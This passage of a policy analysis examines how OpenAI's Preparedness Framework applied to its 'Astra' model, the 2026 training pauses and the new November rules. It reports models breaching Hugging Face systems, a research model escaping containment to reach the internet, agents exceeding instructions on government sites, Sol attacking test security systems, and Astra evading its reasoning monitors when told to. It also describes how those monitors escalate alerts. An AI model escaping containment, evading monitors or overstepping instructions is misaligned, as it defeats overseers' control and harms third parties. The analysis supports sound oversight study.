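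| Cybersecurity | Removes obstacles to attacking on a large scale, for example by automating whole operations | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without people, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

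A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at Critical needs them during development as well, even if OpenAI never plans to release it, because someone could steal or misuse it, or it could act against its developers' wishes. For cybersecurity at Critical, the framework also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". The wording for the other two areas is almost identical.

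Under a literal reading, the halt ends once OpenAI has written down a standard, although other passages require the safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently. OpenAI had no such standard in 2025. An appendix gave examples of safeguards for High and ways of testing them, but none for Critical. OpenAI had no Critical models then, and wrote that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level".

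A halt at Critical also comes late, because by then the company has a model with the ability it worried about. The framework partly allows for this by requiring extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, but it requires a halt only when a model reaches the threshold.

OpenAI applies the rule to itself. A Safety Advisory Group appointed by the company's leadership reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and can do so without the group. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Like Anthropic, OpenAI left itself an exception that depends on what competitors do. It may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. To do so, it must say so publicly, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stay more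 protective than that developer.

### Three assessments of Astra

Accounts differ on whether Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity or only might have, largely because OpenAI's own position changed over 25 days.

- On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical abilities.
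- On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold.
- On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that Astra "meets" it, the first model the company had placed at that level.

The last assessment superseded the other two. Astra had scored perfectly on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. In expert-led tests, it also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and worked out how to exploit them.

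OpenAI deserves some credit for how it handled the threshold. The framework promised to publish results only for major releases, but the company disclosed a possible Critical rating within a day, while it was still testing. It also kept the threshold's 2025 definition as Astra approached it, whereas Anthropic had replaced its next threshold for AI research in similar circumstances.

### What stopped in July and August

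In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing some training for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems. The pause covered reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

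This pause was a response to the incident, not to Astra's rating. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company introduced strict new controls on training and found "soon after" that Astra might be Critical. Astra had not taken part in the incident, and OpenAI had not rated any earlier model Critical. A model that was less capable by the framework's measure had therefore already done the kind of thing OpenAI feared from a Critical one.

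OpenAI imposed further restrictions because Astra might be rated Critical. On 7 August it paused any internal activity involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It already required monitoring when its strongest models used tools, such as a code interpreter, in training and tests. It now required monitoring whenever Astra used tools.

OpenAI's monitoring uses small detectors to examine the model's internal activity at every step. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing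 power needed to run the monitored models, not to the company's total computing power.

The company also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra, while it did smaller-scale work to check its safeguards. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

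### Astra came out before the new rules

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework. The dates show how far the company had got with the rewrite when it released Astra.

| Date | The model | The rules |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | No Critical models | Second version of the framework, with an update expected before any model reaches Critical |
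| 7 August 2026 | Astra possibly Critical | 2025 framework, with new internal security requirements |
| 18 August | Largest training run on hold | OpenAI promises to revise the framework |
| 28 August | Large run restarts | New requirements in place for that run |
| 1 September | Astra rated Critical | OpenAI outlines the safeguards that Critical abilities require |
| 3 September | Astra released | 2025 framework |
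| 28 September | Second pause under way | OpenAI is "working on a framework" for safety arguments about training |
| 18 November | Second pause over | OpenAI publishes rules covering training, staff use and release |

OpenAI therefore went ahead with Astra before rewriting the framework, contrary to what it had expected in 2025. It restarted the large run four days before publicly rating Astra as Critical. The complete halt described in the framework never happened, because OpenAI continued smaller-scale work on Astra throughout August.

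OpenAI can argue that it still complied. The framework called for a halt only until the company had specified suitable safeguards, and did not require it to publish them in a new version of the framework. In its 1 September announcement, OpenAI said that safeguards must prevent criminals from using Astra for serious attacks, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. It judged that Astra's safeguards were sufficient under the framework. But OpenAI only outlined these requirements briefly, in the same announcement as its verdict. Outsiders could read many of the test results, but had no Critical standard set in advance to compare them with.

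By the release, OpenAI had changed its safeguards considerably but not its framework. Internally, it had isolated Astra more strictly, encrypted saved copies of the model and required the model to pass an evaluation before staff could use it. For customers, it added monitoring that can stop a task if the model seems to be exceeding its instructions. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cybersecurity functions, with wider access for defenders to follow.

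OpenAI also trained Astra to behave differently. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then tested whether the models, when given very hard hacking tasks, would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that passing such tests without failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

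OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports a result that was worse than before. Astra had more control than Sol over its written reasoning, which the monitors read, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was generally less obedient than Sol, and considered it better aligned overall. But the company was releasing its most dangerous model to date with monitoring that would work less well if the model tried to deceive it.

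Almost all of these changes are to safeguards, and the main change to the project itself was a delay. Astra can still find and exploit unknown flaws, and OpenAI relies on the model's training, the monitors and access limits to prevent it from doing so for the wrong people.

### The pause of 20 September to 1 October

Less than three weeks after the release, OpenAI stopped work again because a research model had gained limited internet access from an environment meant to prevent it. This pause, from 20 September to 1 October, was broader than the first. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it covered the training and evaluation of the company's most capable models and their use with tools.

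The monitoring system worked better than the response to its alerts. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

OpenAI planned to resume work after checking its repairs and attacking its own defences to find remaining weaknesses. It planned to abandon the partly trained model involved and start a new run with better alignment. This goes further than adding a safeguard, although the new model was presumably meant to serve much the same purpose as the old one.

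The pause became public in a week of other bad news for OpenAI. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes several incidents over the summer in which the company's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, went beyond their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI said that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again as AI developed. President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so the pressure to stop came more from lawmakers, outside experts and the incidents themselves than from the White House.

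OpenAI paused training because of what a model had done, and decided to resume only after repairing the systems that should have contained it. This pause did not require any model to cross a new capability threshold.

### The November rules

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for a different kind of checkpoint. A safety case, as used in the nuclear and aviation industries, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI wrote that it should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run at the frontier. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI ability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted.

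OpenAI published the fuller rules on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. They divide a model's life into research, use by staff, and public release. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next, and has introduced safety cases to support these decisions.

The rules are strictest about what happened in September. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that the system automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that its model has reached the internet. A central control can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The delay in September came from a failed automatic shutdown and the time it took someone to step in, so the 35-second limit will help only if someone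 gives the order promptly.

These reviews work like the stage gate for the SPICE balloon, except that OpenAI both runs the project and controls the gate. They also fill a gap in the 2025 framework, which focused on what a model could do. Under the November rules, OpenAI can stop a training run because containment has failed, whatever the model's rating. But OpenAI uses the reviews to assess whether a model is safe enough to continue to the next stage, and a model can pass all of them without anyone considering whether the company should be building it.

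### Did the rule stop the work?

On the favourable reading, OpenAI defined a danger level years in advance, found that a valuable model had reached it, and slowed down despite the expense and delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the framework required the slowdown, and suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of cyber risks. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

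On the less favourable reading, the July incident forced OpenAI to stop, and the framework gave it a respectable way to describe what followed. Hugging Face's systems had been breached, and the attack later led to a Senate investigation. A company in that position would probably have tightened its security and paused some training even without a published threshold. The broadest pause, in September, also followed an incident.

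The dates support the second reading for the two-week pause, but not for everything that happened in August. On 7 August, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools because of the possible Critical rating, and it paused the activities that fell short of its new requirements. The framework requires safeguards during development as well as at release, which gave the company a reason to do this. Most likely, the incident stopped the training and the threshold then raised the standard for resuming it.

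A company frightened by one breach might have put the same restrictions on its best hacking model without any framework. In June 2025, with no such crisis to prompt it, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards and more testing as its models approached the High threshold for biology. That suggests the framework can influence safeguards in ordinary times. But High does not require a halt, so this case does not show that OpenAI would stop work on a promising model without an incident.

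The burden on OpenAI is equally hard to measure from outside. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first announcing that it might be Critical. The company had given no clear release date before that announcement, so outsiders cannot calculate the length of the delay. In its August announcements, OpenAI gave a figure for the cost of monitoring but not for lost sales or research time.

Former employees had given people reason to doubt that OpenAI would accept much delay. In May 2024, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who jointly led its team on controlling future AI systems, left the company, and Leike wrote publicly that it had put products ahead of safety. Their departures are not direct evidence about OpenAI's 2026 decisions, but they help explain why critics want someone other than its leadership to decide when a model is ready.

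### A proposal for shared limits

OpenAI had begun asking for common rules before the November rules appeared. In October, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* promised detailed proposals for "pacing the frontier" through agreements between developers and government action. OpenAI published its proposal on 30 November, the day Anthropic announced its delay. Like Anthropic, it argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors.

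*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises the plan. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as confidence in safety grew and people's abilities improved. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to tell when a model has reached a limit. The company has published how its own models' perplexity has changed over time, to help establish a common scale. Developers can measure perplexity often during training with little compute, so a limit could apply before a model showed a dangerous ability. But perplexity measures general skill at prediction, and two models with similar scores could differ greatly in how well they hack or how reliably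 they follow instructions.

OpenAI wants the first safety check to test how well people can monitor a model. It has not said where the first limit should be or what a developer would have to do to pass, and those details would determine whether the check ever stopped a release. For example, OpenAI released Astra after finding that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and a check that forbade any such decline would have prevented that release.
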